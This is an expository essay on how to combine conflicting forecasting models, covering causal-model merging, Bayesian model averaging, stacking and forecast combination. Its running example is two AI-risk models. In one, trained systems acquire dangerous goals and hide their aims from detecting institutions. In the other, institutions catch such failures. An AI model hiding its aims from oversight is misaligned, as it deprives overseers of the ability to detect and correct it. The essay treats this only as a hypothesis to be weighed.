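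Splitting models also lets modelers reuse the pieces. Alrajeh and colleagues outline models of two British child-abuse cases, the deaths of Victoria Climbié and Peter Connelly (Baby P). Both models have pieces for the police, the courts, the medical system and the family. Models A and B describe the same AI systems and institutions, so splitting them could confine their conflict to the piece on detection and allow the other pieces to be merged.

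### Weights on groups of models

Merging still requires weights. Alrajeh and colleagues assign a probability to each group of experts whose models are compatible, because some members of a compatible group may be wrong. They start with the policymaker's confidence in each expert and treat the experts as independent. For each group, they multiply the chances that its members are right by the chances that everyone else is wrong. They then discard the incompatible groups and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

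In the paper's example, three experts on famine have confidence levels of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Experts 2 and 3 have compatible models, but Expert 1's model conflicts with both. The chance that Experts 2 and 3 are right and Expert 1 is wrong is 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18. The chances that only Expert 1, only Expert 2 or only Expert 3 is right are 0.08, 0.18 and 0.12, respectively. After rescaling these four values to sum to 1, the merged model of Experts 2 and 3 has a probability of 0.32, and the three experts' individual models have probabilities of 0.14, 0.32 and 0.21.

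The independence assumption is doubtful. Expert 3's model is Expert 2's with corruption added as a cause of conflict, so Expert 3 cannot be right if Expert 2 is wrong. But the formula gives a probability of 0.21 to Expert 3 being right and Expert 2 being wrong. Rescaling also assumes that at least one expert is right.

No compatible group contains both Model A and Model B, so if we are equally confident in them, the method gives each a weight of 0.5. This is the mixture the colleague started with.

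Experts may also be unsure of their own models. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) warns that fixing each expert's graph before combining the graphs can discard information about that uncertainty. Alrajeh and colleagues let an expert submit several models, each with a probability, which preserves at least some of that information.

### Experts who looked at different things

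An arrow can be missing from a model because the expert tested for an effect and found none, or because the expert never considered it. The compatibility test does not distinguish these two cases. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, distinguish them by recording which possible causes each expert considered for each variable.

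Their example is a chemical reaction that needs a minimum total amount of two reactants. The first expert studies the reaction and has found that the minimum is 9 units in freezing conditions, 5 in cool conditions and 4 in hot ones. The second studies how one of the reactants forms, and knows that freezing temperatures increase the amount of that reactant by 2 units. The second expert has never considered whether temperature affects the reaction, and uses a minimum of 5 units at every temperature.

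Friedenberg and Halpern say that one expert's model "can explain" another's account of a variable if the first expert considered every cause the second did and the model can reproduce each of the second expert's results under some background conditions. The reaction expert's model can explain the other expert's fixed minimum of 5, because 5 is the right figure in cool conditions. The merged model therefore takes the minimum from the reaction expert and the formation of the reactant from the other expert.

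Unlike the mergers of Alrajeh and colleagues, this merger overturns some of the original conclusions. The second expert would have expected 6 units to react in freezing conditions, but in the merged model they do not. The merged model keeps the second expert's observations, on the assumption that they came from a cool laboratory.

Part of the conflict between Models A and B may be of this kind. Perhaps Model B's forecaster never considered systems that hide their aims. Model A's forecaster could then explain a good record of detection by the fact that the systems so far were too weak to hide anything. But perhaps Model A's forecaster never considered how much operators learn from failures. Each would then have overlooked something the other considered, and neither model could explain the other under this definition. Friedenberg and Halpern advise doing more experiments when models cannot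 be combined.

### Extending Models A and B

The colleague can still build a larger model by hand. Let D mean that trained systems acquire dangerous goals, and R that institutions catch failures. Model A assumes D without R, and Model B assumes R without D. A model with both variables has to cover four cases, and the colleague might estimate the risk of catastrophe in each as follows:

| | Institutions catch failures (R) | Institutions miss failures |
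|---|---|---|
| Systems acquire dangerous goals (D) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Systems do not acquire them | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If D and R are independent and each has a probability of one half, each of the four cases has a probability of one quarter. The risk is then (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.02 + 0.05)/4 = 0.1425. The average of Models A and B was higher, at 0.21, because it left out two of the four cases.

Leaving them out amounts to a strong assumption, namely that institutions work exactly when nothing dangerous is going on. We can see how much this matters by varying the connection between D and R. Keep the probability of each at one half, and let q be the probability that both are true. Then

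risk = 0.21 − 0.27q

The average corresponds to q = 0, where the risk is 0.21. If D and R are independent, q = 0.25 and the risk is 0.1425. If dangerous systems are good at hiding, D makes R less likely, so q is smaller and the risk is closer to 0.21. If frightening discoveries lead governments to build better institutions, q is larger and the risk is lower. In the extreme case where D and R always occur together, the risk is 0.075.

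The larger model also changes what the colleague should learn from evidence. Suppose researchers prove that trained systems do acquire dangerous goals. In the mixture of Models A and B, this would show that Model A is right, and therefore that institutions fail. The risk would rise to 0.40, even though the researchers learned nothing about institutions. In the larger model with D and R independent, it would rise to 0.25, because whether institutions work would still be uncertain.

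Interventions also become easier to compare. Making sure that institutions catch failures would reduce the risk from 0.1425 to 0.06, the average of 0.10 and 0.02. Preventing dangerous goals would reduce it to 0.035, the average of 0.02 and 0.05.

A larger model does not always help. The colleague could add a variable S that equals A or B with equal probability and determines which model's rules apply. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase "random switch" for an unobserved influence that selects the rule connecting a variable to its causes. A switch like this can turn any mixture into a single causal model. But S just represents the colleague's uncertainty. The risk is still 0.21, and all the other calculations give the same results as the mixture.

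D and R are more useful than S only if they connect to things people can observe or change. For example, researchers might test trained systems for dangerous goals, and auditors might plant known faults and count how many an institution catches. A government could fund more of either kind of work.

### Are the new cases just guesses?

Models A and B supply only two of the four numbers, 0.40 and 0.02. The colleague made up the other two. If x is the risk when both D and R are true and y is the risk when neither is, independence gives

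risk = 0.105 + 0.25(x + y)

If x and y are unrestricted, the risk could be anywhere from 0.105 to 0.605. It seems reasonable to assume that dangerous goals never lower the risk and that working institutions never raise it. Then x and y each lie between 0.02 and 0.40, and the risk lies between 0.115 and 0.305. The midpoint of that range is 0.21, the same as the average of Models A and B. The lower figure of 0.1425 therefore comes entirely from the colleague's guesses of 0.10 and 0.05.

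More precisely, it comes from an assumption about how D and R interact. If their effects simply added up, x + y would be 0.42 and the risk would be 0.21, however closely D and R were connected. In the colleague's table, working institutions reduce the risk by 0.30 if systems have dangerous goals, but by only 0.03 otherwise.

Separate studies of D and R might not reveal this interaction. Russo and Somers (2026), in *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge*, consider two people who each know how one cause affects a shared outcome, averaged over the other cause. They prove that, under weak conditions, infinitely many joint models fit both findings but disagree about the effect of changing both causes at once. In their example, one line of research finds that a year with a much better teacher raises adult earnings by about 1.3%, and another finds that a childhood year in a much better area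 raises them by about 0.5%. Neither shows whether good teachers help most in poor areas, most in good areas, or equally everywhere.

The colleague's table has the same problem. If we add 0.02 to the risk where D and R are both true or both false, and subtract 0.02 in the other two cases, the risks become 0.12, 0.38, 0 and 0.07. The average risk is still 0.25 with dangerous goals and 0.06 with working institutions. Separate studies of the two factors could not distinguish the two tables, even with unlimited data.

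*The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) proposes an alternative to merging in which two people keep their own causal models and exchange knowledge through a less detailed model that is consistent with both about the effects of interventions. Russo and Somers' theorem implies that separate findings may not be enough to determine that shared model.

They suggest two remedies. One is to assume that the effects of the two causes add together. In the earnings example, this makes it possible to calculate how far better teaching would offset the effect of a poor area, but for Models A and B it would just give 0.21 again. The other is to collect data on both causes together. For AI risk, this might mean running a controlled test in which institutions receive AI systems with known dangerous goals, and counting how many they catch.

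The objection is therefore right that, without evidence on the two new cases, 0.1425 is no more reliable than 0.21. But the average also depends on a guess, that both new cases have a probability of zero. The larger model at least shows which measurements are missing.

Gresele and colleagues show that combining models of two separate causes can also rule out some versions of each model, even if nobody has data on both causes together. Suppose a trial finds that a treatment makes no difference to recovery on average. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure as many people as it harms. If another study finds that some unrelated condition completely determines who recovers, the treatment must do nothing. Usually the evidence is weaker, and many joint models remain consistent with it.

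### Contradictions that an extension can hide

A more serious worry is that extra variables can hide a real contradiction. After every incident, the colleague could say that the system must have had dangerous goals if institutions failed and harmless ones if they succeeded. The larger model would then fit any record. Friedenberg and Halpern have a similar concern about explanations that need a different background condition for each result. They suggest treating two models as incompatible if reconciling them takes too many such conditions, or giving the merged model less weight. One of their rules divides the merged model's weight by the number of conditions before rescaling. In one of their examples, this lowers the weight of a merged model that needs four conditions from about 0.47 to 0.28.

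The contradiction between Models A and B could be hidden in the case where D and R are both true. One forecaster may believe that systems with dangerous goals would do the same harm even if institutions were good at catching failures, so the risk is still 0.40. The other may believe that such institutions would contain even these systems, so the risk is 0.02. In that case, the colleague's figure of 0.10 is another compromise that neither forecaster believes. If they accept the rest of the table, the overall risk is 0.2175 on one view and 0.1225 on the other. They still disagree, but about one case they can both describe, and by much less than when their estimates were 0.40 and 0.02.

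R must also mean the same thing in both models. Alrajeh and colleagues assume that experts who use the same variable are referring to the same phenomenon, and their method does not deal with cases where they aren't. Detection refers to hidden aims in Model A and to ordinary faults in Model B, so the colleague may need a separate variable for each, which would mean eight cases instead of four.

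## Bayesian model averaging and its critics

If the colleague cannot merge Models A and B, data may still show how much weight each deserves. The testers' discovery in an earlier example moved the weights from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. Bayesian model averaging, the standard Bayesian way to average over models, does the same calculation with a whole dataset. Write y for the data and M₁, M₂ and so on for the models. The weight of model k is then

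P(Mₖ | y) = P(y | Mₖ) P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(y | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ)

P(Mₖ) is the model's prior weight, which the analyst chooses before seeing the data. P(y | Mₖ) is its marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the data in advance. Most models have parameters θ whose values are unknown, so the analyst also has to choose a prior distribution for these and average over it:

P(y | Mₖ) = ∫ P(y | θ, Mₖ) P(θ | Mₖ) dθ

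The combined forecast is a linear pool of the models' forecasts with these weights. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and it was 4 for the testers' discovery.

### When the method is optimal

Yao and colleagues explain that the method is optimal if the list of models covers everything that could have generated the data and the priors are correct. Suppose that in each of a huge number of worlds, somebody draws a model according to the prior weights, draws its parameters from their prior, and lets it generate data. Among the worlds whose data match ours, model k generated a share P(Mₖ | y), so the Bayesian average gives an event a probability equal to the proportion of these worlds in which it happens. No other forecast from the same data can score better on average.

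People still use Bayesian model averaging because picking one model might discard the one that generated the data. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026), a paper on the chances of several extremes occurring together, gives this reason for averaging models instead of picking one.

The argument says nothing about a world that none of the models could have produced. Statisticians therefore distinguish three situations:

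- A problem is M-closed if the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is.
- It is M-complete if a true model exists and the analyst can conceive of it, but has to work with a list of simpler substitutes.
- It is M-open if none of the models on the list is true and nobody can write down the true one.

*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) uses a stricter definition of M-open, in which nobody can even conceive of a true model. Estimating AI risk is M-open at least in the ordinary sense. Models A and B are incompatible, so at most one of them is right about detection, but Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one is right about everything.

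### Uncertainty about one true model

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls the method "soft model selection". The weights express uncertainty about which single model produced all the data. As data accumulate, this uncertainty shrinks and nearly all the weight goes to one model.

Minka's example has three overlapping circles and a set of points. The correct label for a point is "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles and "x" otherwise. Each circle is a hypothesis that labels the points inside it "o". A majority vote of the three hypotheses is always right. Bayesian model averaging starts near that vote but gets worse with more training data, because one circle fits slightly better than the others and ends up with all the weight. This would happen even if that circle's error rate were 19.99% and the others' were 20%.

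The note was a response to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had found that Bayesian model averaging did worst among several ways of combining models. Minka proposes keeping Bayes' rule but making each hypothesis a weighted combination of the circles. The data then lead to the equal vote. This is a kind of extension, since the new hypotheses include possibilities that the original three left out.

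### A fair coin and two wrong models

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only models on the list put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Both start with a weight of one half. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

odds for the 0.6 model = 1.5^(heads − tails)

If two models with equal prior weight put a coin's probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4, and the coin is actually fair, both are equally wrong. In 1,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32. With 516 heads and 484 tails, the odds favour the 0.6 model by 1.5³², or roughly 430,000 to 1. With 484 heads, the same odds would favour the 0.4 model. In about four out of five such experiments, the odds for one of the models exceed 20 to 1.

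After 516 heads, the Bayesian average puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 0.6. The equally weighted average gives exactly 0.5. A third option is to replace both models with one that treats the chance of heads as a free parameter, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. That model gives 0.516, and its estimate gets closer to 0.5 as the flips continue. The expected squared errors on the next flip are 0.26 for the Bayesian average, 0.25 for the equal average and 0.2503 for the free-parameter model.

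The equal average does best here only because the models are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true chance of heads were 0.55, the equal average and the Bayesian average would both end up wrong by 0.05. If it were 0.6, the Bayesian average would be right, and if it were 0.7, no weighting of the two models could get above 0.6. The estimate of the free parameter would eventually converge to the true value in every case, so the extended model is the better one to keep.

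*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), a paper on evolutionary trees, calls this the fair-coin paradox and notes that the method becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable. The paradox arises only when the models err in opposite directions. If they put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.42, the data steadily favour 0.42, which is closer to the true value of 0.5. Models A and B would err in opposite directions if the truth about detection lay between them.

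According to *Reproducible Model Selection* (2020), a model's weight can keep swinging between almost 0 and almost 1 even as the dataset grows. For the coin, this happens because the majority keeps switching between heads and tails.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in prominent applied studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the weight goes to one model although other measures of fit show no large differences between the models.

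The weights can still be informative when every model is wrong. In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, neuroscientists simulated brain wiring with one model, removed that model from the list of candidates, and used the wiring to weight the rest. Most of the weight went to one or two models. But the models that got no weight were almost all among those least like the true one, so the method was good at ruling out bad candidates.

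*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* defends Bayes factors by arguing that they measure only relative performance. Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times in a row. One model puts the chance of heads at 0.5, and the other puts it somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. The Bayes factor is 101 in favour of the fair coin, although both models fit the data very badly. The defence is reasonable when Bayes factors are used to compare models, but a forecaster who uses them as weights is relying on the favoured model to be roughly right.

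### Priors inside the models

The weights also depend on assumptions that hardly affect the models' own estimates. In the example with 516 heads, the Bayes factor is about 15 in favour of the fair coin over the free-parameter model. If we restrict the free parameter to values between 0.4 and 0.6, its estimate is still 0.516, but the Bayes factor falls to about 3. With equal prior weights, the fair coin's weight then drops from 0.94 to 0.75. This happens because the wider prior put four fifths of its probability on values that the data rule out, which lowered the free-parameter model's marginal likelihood.

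The effect can be much larger. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter that is probably between −1 and 1, with a bell-curve prior whose standard deviation is 10. Widening the prior to 100 or 1,000 would barely change the estimate, but it would divide the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) reject the usual remedy of agreeing on conventional priors, because such priors do not describe any real population of cases. The economic statistician Mark Steel points out in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2019) that collecting more data does not remove the problem either.

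This would make it awkward to average models of AI risk, because most of them are stated in words. Somebody would have to turn a claim like "institutions catch most failures" into a range of numbers, and the width of that range would partly determine Model B's weight.

### Choosing weights for prediction

Stacking sets the weights by how well the combined forecast would have predicted each observation from the others. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing one. After doing this for every observation, the analyst picks the weights that maximize

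(1/n) Σᵢ log [Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)]

where yᵢ is the omitted observation and y₋ᵢ is the rest of the data. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. The quantity being maximized is the average logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 for single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole distributions.

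For the coin with 516 heads, stacking gives weights of 0.58 and 0.42 and a forecast of 0.516, the same as the free parameter gives. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024) explains that a Bayesian weight is the probability that one model generated all the data, while a stacking weight estimates the probability that a new data point comes from that model.

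Yao and colleagues tested stacking on simulated data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, with eight candidate models centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian model averaging moved towards the model centred on 3, while stacking kept a combination of models. In 500 repetitions, stacking had the better logarithmic score except in very small samples. Stacking still could not recover the true curve, because no mixture of the eight models is a single bell curve centred on 3.4.

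They then added copies of the model centred on 4. This raised the weight that Bayesian averaging gave to 4 and made its forecasts worse, but did not affect stacking. The same could happen with AI risk. If five forecasters submit versions of Model A, one submits Model B, and all six start with equal weights, the average risk is 0.34 instead of 0.21, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

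In another simulation, the outcome depended on 15 variables, and each candidate model contained only one of them. Stacking again gave the best predictions in most cases. Bayesian model averaging beat choosing a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew. In a further test, the candidates included the full, true model. With large samples, most methods found it, but the priors on the parameters prevented Bayesian model averaging from doing so.

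Stacking needs a fair amount of data. Yao and colleagues found its leave-one-out estimates poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. Given enough data, stacking can work even when the true model isn't among the candidates. In 50 simulated datasets, *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) found broadly similar accuracy with and without the true model, although the predictions varied more without it. Equal weights often beat fitted weights in forecasting, and Reichelt and colleagues found that they sometimes beat Bayesian weights too, but they can also do very badly.

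Requiring weights to sum to one can be a mistake when each model captures a different part of the truth. Le and Clarke discuss two models that each contain one of two unrelated causes. Stacking gives each model a weight of one half, so the combined predictions are half the size they should be. Suppose irrigation adds ten tonnes to a harvest and fertilizer adds another ten. Averaging a model of irrigation with a model of fertilizer predicts an extra ten tonnes for a farm that uses both, when the right answer is twenty. Le and Clarke get the right answer by letting both weights equal one, which adds the two models together.

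### Models written by a language model

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, tested both methods on statistical models written by a language model. They gave it a description of a forecasting problem, and it wrote 250 candidate models as computer programs. The problems were to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. The researchers fitted every working program to data from 20 counties and tested the combined forecasts on 10 others.

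| Hazard | Largest Bayesian weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score, Bayesian | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Higher scores are better, and stacking made almost no difference to accuracy. But anyone reading the Bayesian weights would have concluded that the data supported only one model, when a combination predicted just as well. For hurricanes, the model with all the Bayesian weight was not among the three with the largest stacking weights. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the stacking weights measure the true uncertainty, which also depends on what the language model included.

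### Expanding the model

The statistician Andrew Gelman helped develop stacking for distributions, but he prefers not to combine separate models. When a reader asked about incompatible models, Gelman recommended a "supermodel" that continuously expands the original options, but admitted he doesn't usually build one. In that exchange, *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model* (2013), he also conceded that averaging can beat a larger model when the analyst must use vague priors.

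In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue for forming a larger model that includes both competing models as special cases, rather than putting 40% of one's belief in one and 60% in the other. Their example is two theories of voting. In the proximity theory, people prefer the party closest to their own views. In the directional theory, they prefer parties on their side of an issue, and more strongly if the party is further from the centre. In the larger model, both proximity and direction can affect voters' preferences.

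They also describe a model extension that nobody had listed in advance. Gelman and Gary King were studying how redrawing electoral districts affected partisan bias in US state legislatures. Their original model assumed that redistricting shifted this bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that the model did not fit, so they let the effect depend on how biased the legislature had been before. The main effect turned out to be a reduction in bias, whichever party it had favoured, which no weighted average of constant-shift models would have revealed.

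However, extension can do badly when data are scarce. Yao and colleagues reanalysed 94 observations from US Senate elections using both theories of voting. The two theories' measures were highly correlated, and the full model implied that Democratic candidates did worse where they were closer to voters' views. Averaging over 48 smaller models, none of which contained both measures, made this odd result statistically insignificant. In a separate simulation with at most 50 observations, a mixture model that estimated its weights and parameters together took about 30 times as long as stacking and predicted worse. Extension has the same problem in the coin example. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the model with a free parameter gives heads a probability of 0.67, whereas the equal average still gives 0.5.

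A larger model cannot cover everything either. Gelman and Shalizi say that a model containing every possibility consistent with our knowledge would be too messy to use. Adding a "none of the above" option does not solve this, because nobody knows what data it predicts. Gelman and Yao describe modelling as a sequence in which each model works until a case arises that it cannot handle, and its replacement works for longer. Nobody can specify the later models in advance, so neither averaging nor expansion can include them.

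### The defence from economics

Steel begins his defence of model averaging by noting that researchers who don't use it often choose one model and treat it as true. One of his examples is a study of whether executions deter murder, which compared 20 models with different reasonable assumptions. Their estimates ranged from 20.9 lives saved per execution to 63.6 lives lost. Choosing any one model would have hidden that range. The study contributed to a US National Academy of Sciences report that found no evidence for or against deterrence. The disagreement between the models was the useful result here, and averaging their estimates would have hidden it too.

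Averaging itself was more useful in research on economic growth. Some influential papers had concluded that institutions were the only robust cause of development, and another had concluded that trade was the dominant cause. When researchers applied Bayesian model averaging to a wider set of models, they found that institutions, trade and geography all mattered.

However, these theories of growth are compatible, and Steel notes that evidence for one does not count against another. The usual list of models includes every combination of the candidate variables, so one model contains them all. Averaging is then close to extending the model, and Gelman describes such averaging as a rough version of model expansion. A list of only Models A and B has no combined model. Steel also restricts averaging to quantities that mean the same thing in every model, which excludes detection here.

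Steel accepts that economic problems are usually M-open. He treats a model's prior weight as the belief that it will be a useful proxy for the truth, so using the method does not require believing that any model is exactly true. He also quotes the statistician Edward George, who argues that a mixture can approximate truths that no single model on the list can. But as the coin example shows, data can move all the weight to one model, which leaves no mixture. George's argument is more convincing for small samples, or for stacking.

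### Weights for AI risk

Stacking needs observed outcomes to score the models against, and there are none for existential catastrophe. The weights have to come from judgement or from how well the models predict other things, as they do when climate scientists weight models by past performance.

Suppose a group scores Models A and B on 100 independent questions about AI over the next two years. Model A gives every event a probability of 0.6, Model B gives 0.4, and the true chance is 0.5. In a typical result, 55 or 45 of the events happen, and the odds then favour one model by about 58 to 1. Averaging with these Bayesian weights puts the risk of catastrophe at about 0.39 in one case and 0.03 in the other, while stacking puts it at 0.305 or 0.115. Chance would move the estimate a long way with either method, though less with stacking.

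Real near-term questions may separate the models even less well, because the *AI 2027* team and the proponents of AI as normal technology expect much the same over the next few years. Success on such questions may also be a poor guide to the longer term. Gelman and Yao note that a model that predicts well one day ahead will not necessarily predict best a year ahead.

Questions about detection would be more informative, since Models A and B disagree on the answers. Auditors could run the planted-fault test from the previous section on each new generation of systems. The forecaster would still have to judge whether results from today's systems apply to much more capable ones that may be trying to hide their aims.

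## Forecasts scored against known outcomes

Nobody can check a forecast of existential catastrophe against a record of outcomes. But researchers have scored many thousands of forecasts about sales, inflation, politics and war, and averages of those forecasts have usually done well. Much of this research follows a 1969 paper by the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, who worked out the best weights for averaging two forecasts.

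### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose two forecasts of the same quantity are both right on average. Their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Bates and Granger's weight makes this as small as possible:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

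Suppose the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The better forecast then gets a weight of 0.8. Including the worse forecast lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.8, even though its own error variance is 4. Equal weights would give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better forecast alone.

Now let the correlation be 0.5. The formula gives (4 − 1)/(1 + 4 − 2) = 1, so the better forecast gets all the weight. The worse forecast adds nothing because, with these variances and this correlation, the errors behave as if the worse forecaster had copied the better forecast and added random noise.

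### Encompassing

In the second case, economists say that the better forecast encompasses the other, because it already contains everything useful in it. To test for this, they collect past cases and fit the equation

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × (first forecast) + β₂ × (second forecast) + error

The first forecast encompasses the second if β₀ is 0, β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0. A forecaster who has extended Model A to cover what Model B explains could use this test on questions about detection. If Model B's forecasts still received some weight, the extension would have missed something.

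Encompassing seems to conflict with averaging. If two forecasts both deserve weight, each model lacks something the other has, which is a reason to look for a better model. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reports that statisticians made this objection in the 1970s, arguing that if combining a model's forecast with another improves it, the model was wrong to begin with.

Diebold (1989), in *Forecast combination and encompassing*, tried to reconcile the two views while defending averaging on practical grounds. Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, count Diebold among the economists who would rather put all the information into one model than average the forecasts of several. They also cite Diebold for the main exception, that pooling the information is often impossible or too expensive, especially when a forecast is due soon. On this view, people should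 average forecasts only when they cannot pool the information in one model.

### One large model or several small ones

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two unrelated causes and unpredictable noise, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows only the first cause, and another knows only the second. Each forecast has an error variance of 2, and their average has an error variance of 1.5. A model that uses both causes has an error variance of 1, so averaging removes only half of the avoidable error.

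Hendry and Clements (2002) analyse the general form of this case in *Pooling of Forecasts*. If the causes are unrelated, the equal average always beats the worse forecast, but it beats the better one only if the better model's missing cause contributes more than a third as much variance as the other model's. They describe the average as insurance against ending up with the worst forecast. The joint model is still best as long as the process that generates the data stays the same.

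That result assumes that the forecasters know how strong each cause is. Huang and Lee show what happens when they have to estimate this from data. Every extra variable in a model brings another estimate, which is partly wrong. With T observations, k variables and a noise variance of σ², the large model's expected squared error is about

σ² + σ² × k/T

Suppose each of two unrelated causes has an effect one tenth the size of the noise. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the average of two one-cause models has an expected squared error of about 1.01, compared with about 1.02 for the two-cause model, even though the two-cause model is correct. The two errors are equal at about 300 observations, and with 1,000 the two-cause model has the lower error.

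Huang and Lee also compared the approaches on real data, using 12 variables to predict how much more US shares would earn than safe investments. Forecast averages with equal or nearly equal weights generally did best and beat every method that pooled the information first. Huang and Lee show that if the large model omits a relevant cause, averaging smaller models can beat it even with unlimited data.

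This makes it difficult to extend Model A. The larger model in the earlier section needed risk estimates for two new cases, and the colleague had no data on either. A compromise is to combine the original model with its extension. Clark and McCracken derive the best weights for this when the added variables matter but have little predictive power.

### The record of simple averages

Bates and Granger tested their method on monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles for 1953. One set of forecasts came from exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight, and the other from a statistical model that predicts a series from its own past. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces the results. The two sets had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their equally weighted average had an error of 150.

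Clemen reviewed the research up to 1989, with an annotated bibliography of over 200 items, and called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts makes them more accurate, whether they are statistical forecasts or human judgements. In the M-competition, researchers applied many forecasting methods to 1,001 economic series. They also tested two ways of combining the methods, and the simple average did better than the weighted one. The simple average also did well on most types of series, which matters when forecasters don't know in advance which method will suit a new problem.

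Wang and colleagues extend the record to 2022. The M4 competition used 100,000 series, and a simple equally weighted combination came third on the yearly ones. The method that came second overall was also a combination, but it used machine learning to weight nine models based on 42 features of each series, which might describe its trend or seasonal pattern, for example. Unequal weights can therefore work very well when there are tens of thousands of other series to learn from.

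### The forecast combination puzzle

With less data, equal weights often beat weights that should be better in theory. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, though Elliott notes that Bates and Granger had already seen it in their own results.

The usual explanation is that nobody knows the best weights and estimating them introduces errors. Suppose two forecasts have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1. The best weights are equal and give an error variance of 0.5. If an analyst relies on a short record and chooses weights of 0.65 and 0.35 instead, the variance rises to 0.545.

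Better weights may also improve the forecast only slightly. The three figures from the airline example imply that the two methods' errors had a correlation of about 0.56. The best weights in hindsight were therefore about 0.52 and 0.48, which would have reduced the squared error of 150 by only about 0.1. Elliott shows that such gains are often too small to offset errors in estimating the weights.

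Correlations are especially hard to estimate, and Clemen reports that weights generally worked better when researchers ignored the correlations. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, someone who wrongly assumed no correlation would use weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined forecast's error variance would be 1.12, compared with 1 for the best weights and 1.75 for equal ones.

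Another explanation Wang and colleagues give is that conditions change, so weights that fitted the past may not fit the future. They also report that some researchers blame errors in the weights, while others have found that in large samples the variation in performance comes entirely from estimating the models themselves.

Errors in a combined forecast tend to follow a pattern over time, so past errors help to predict the next one. The 2026 paper on the airline data suggests that this is also part of the problem. Correcting for the pattern reduced the squared error in the airline example from 150 to 103, a larger gain than averaging had achieved. The correction also made estimated weights competitive again in cases where they had performed badly. Hendry and Clements had reached a similar conclusion about the same data. They think averaging helped because the level of air traffic had shifted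 and the models were slow to adjust. If so, a model that adjusted faster might have made averaging unnecessary.

None of these explanations makes equal weights neutral. An equal average treats the forecasts as interchangeable, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out. That is reasonable for two statistical methods with similar records. Models A and B have no such records, and the colleague weights them equally because nothing better is available.

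### Averages that match no forecast

Squared error can favor a forecast that is almost certain to be wrong. Suppose half of a set of computer models predict that a hurricane will make landfall 200 km north of a town, and the other half predict landfall 200 km south. Each group's forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 km, and one of the groups is right. The average forecast puts landfall at the town, although both groups put the chance of landfall within 50 km of it at less than one in a million.

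| Forecast | Typical error (root mean square) | Chance of being within 50 km |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two groups | 202 km | Almost zero |
| One group, chosen by coin toss | 284 km | 45% |

The average scores better on squared error because it is never 400 km off. But an emergency service that used it would evacuate the town and not the two threatened stretches of coast. In studies that report only squared error, this would count as a success for averaging.

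A linear pool of the whole distributions avoids the problem, as it did for the forecasts about office work. The pool has one peak north of the town and another south of it, so the emergency service would know to prepare both places.

The average risk from Models A and B, 0.21, is less misleading than the average landfall, because it is a probability and not a description of what will happen. But averaging the quantities behind it can be as misleading as averaging landfalls. If Model A implies that auditors will soon catch 10% of dangerous faults and Model B implies 90%, a regulator who planned for the average of 50% would be preparing for a rate that neither forecaster expects.

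### Geopolitical tournaments

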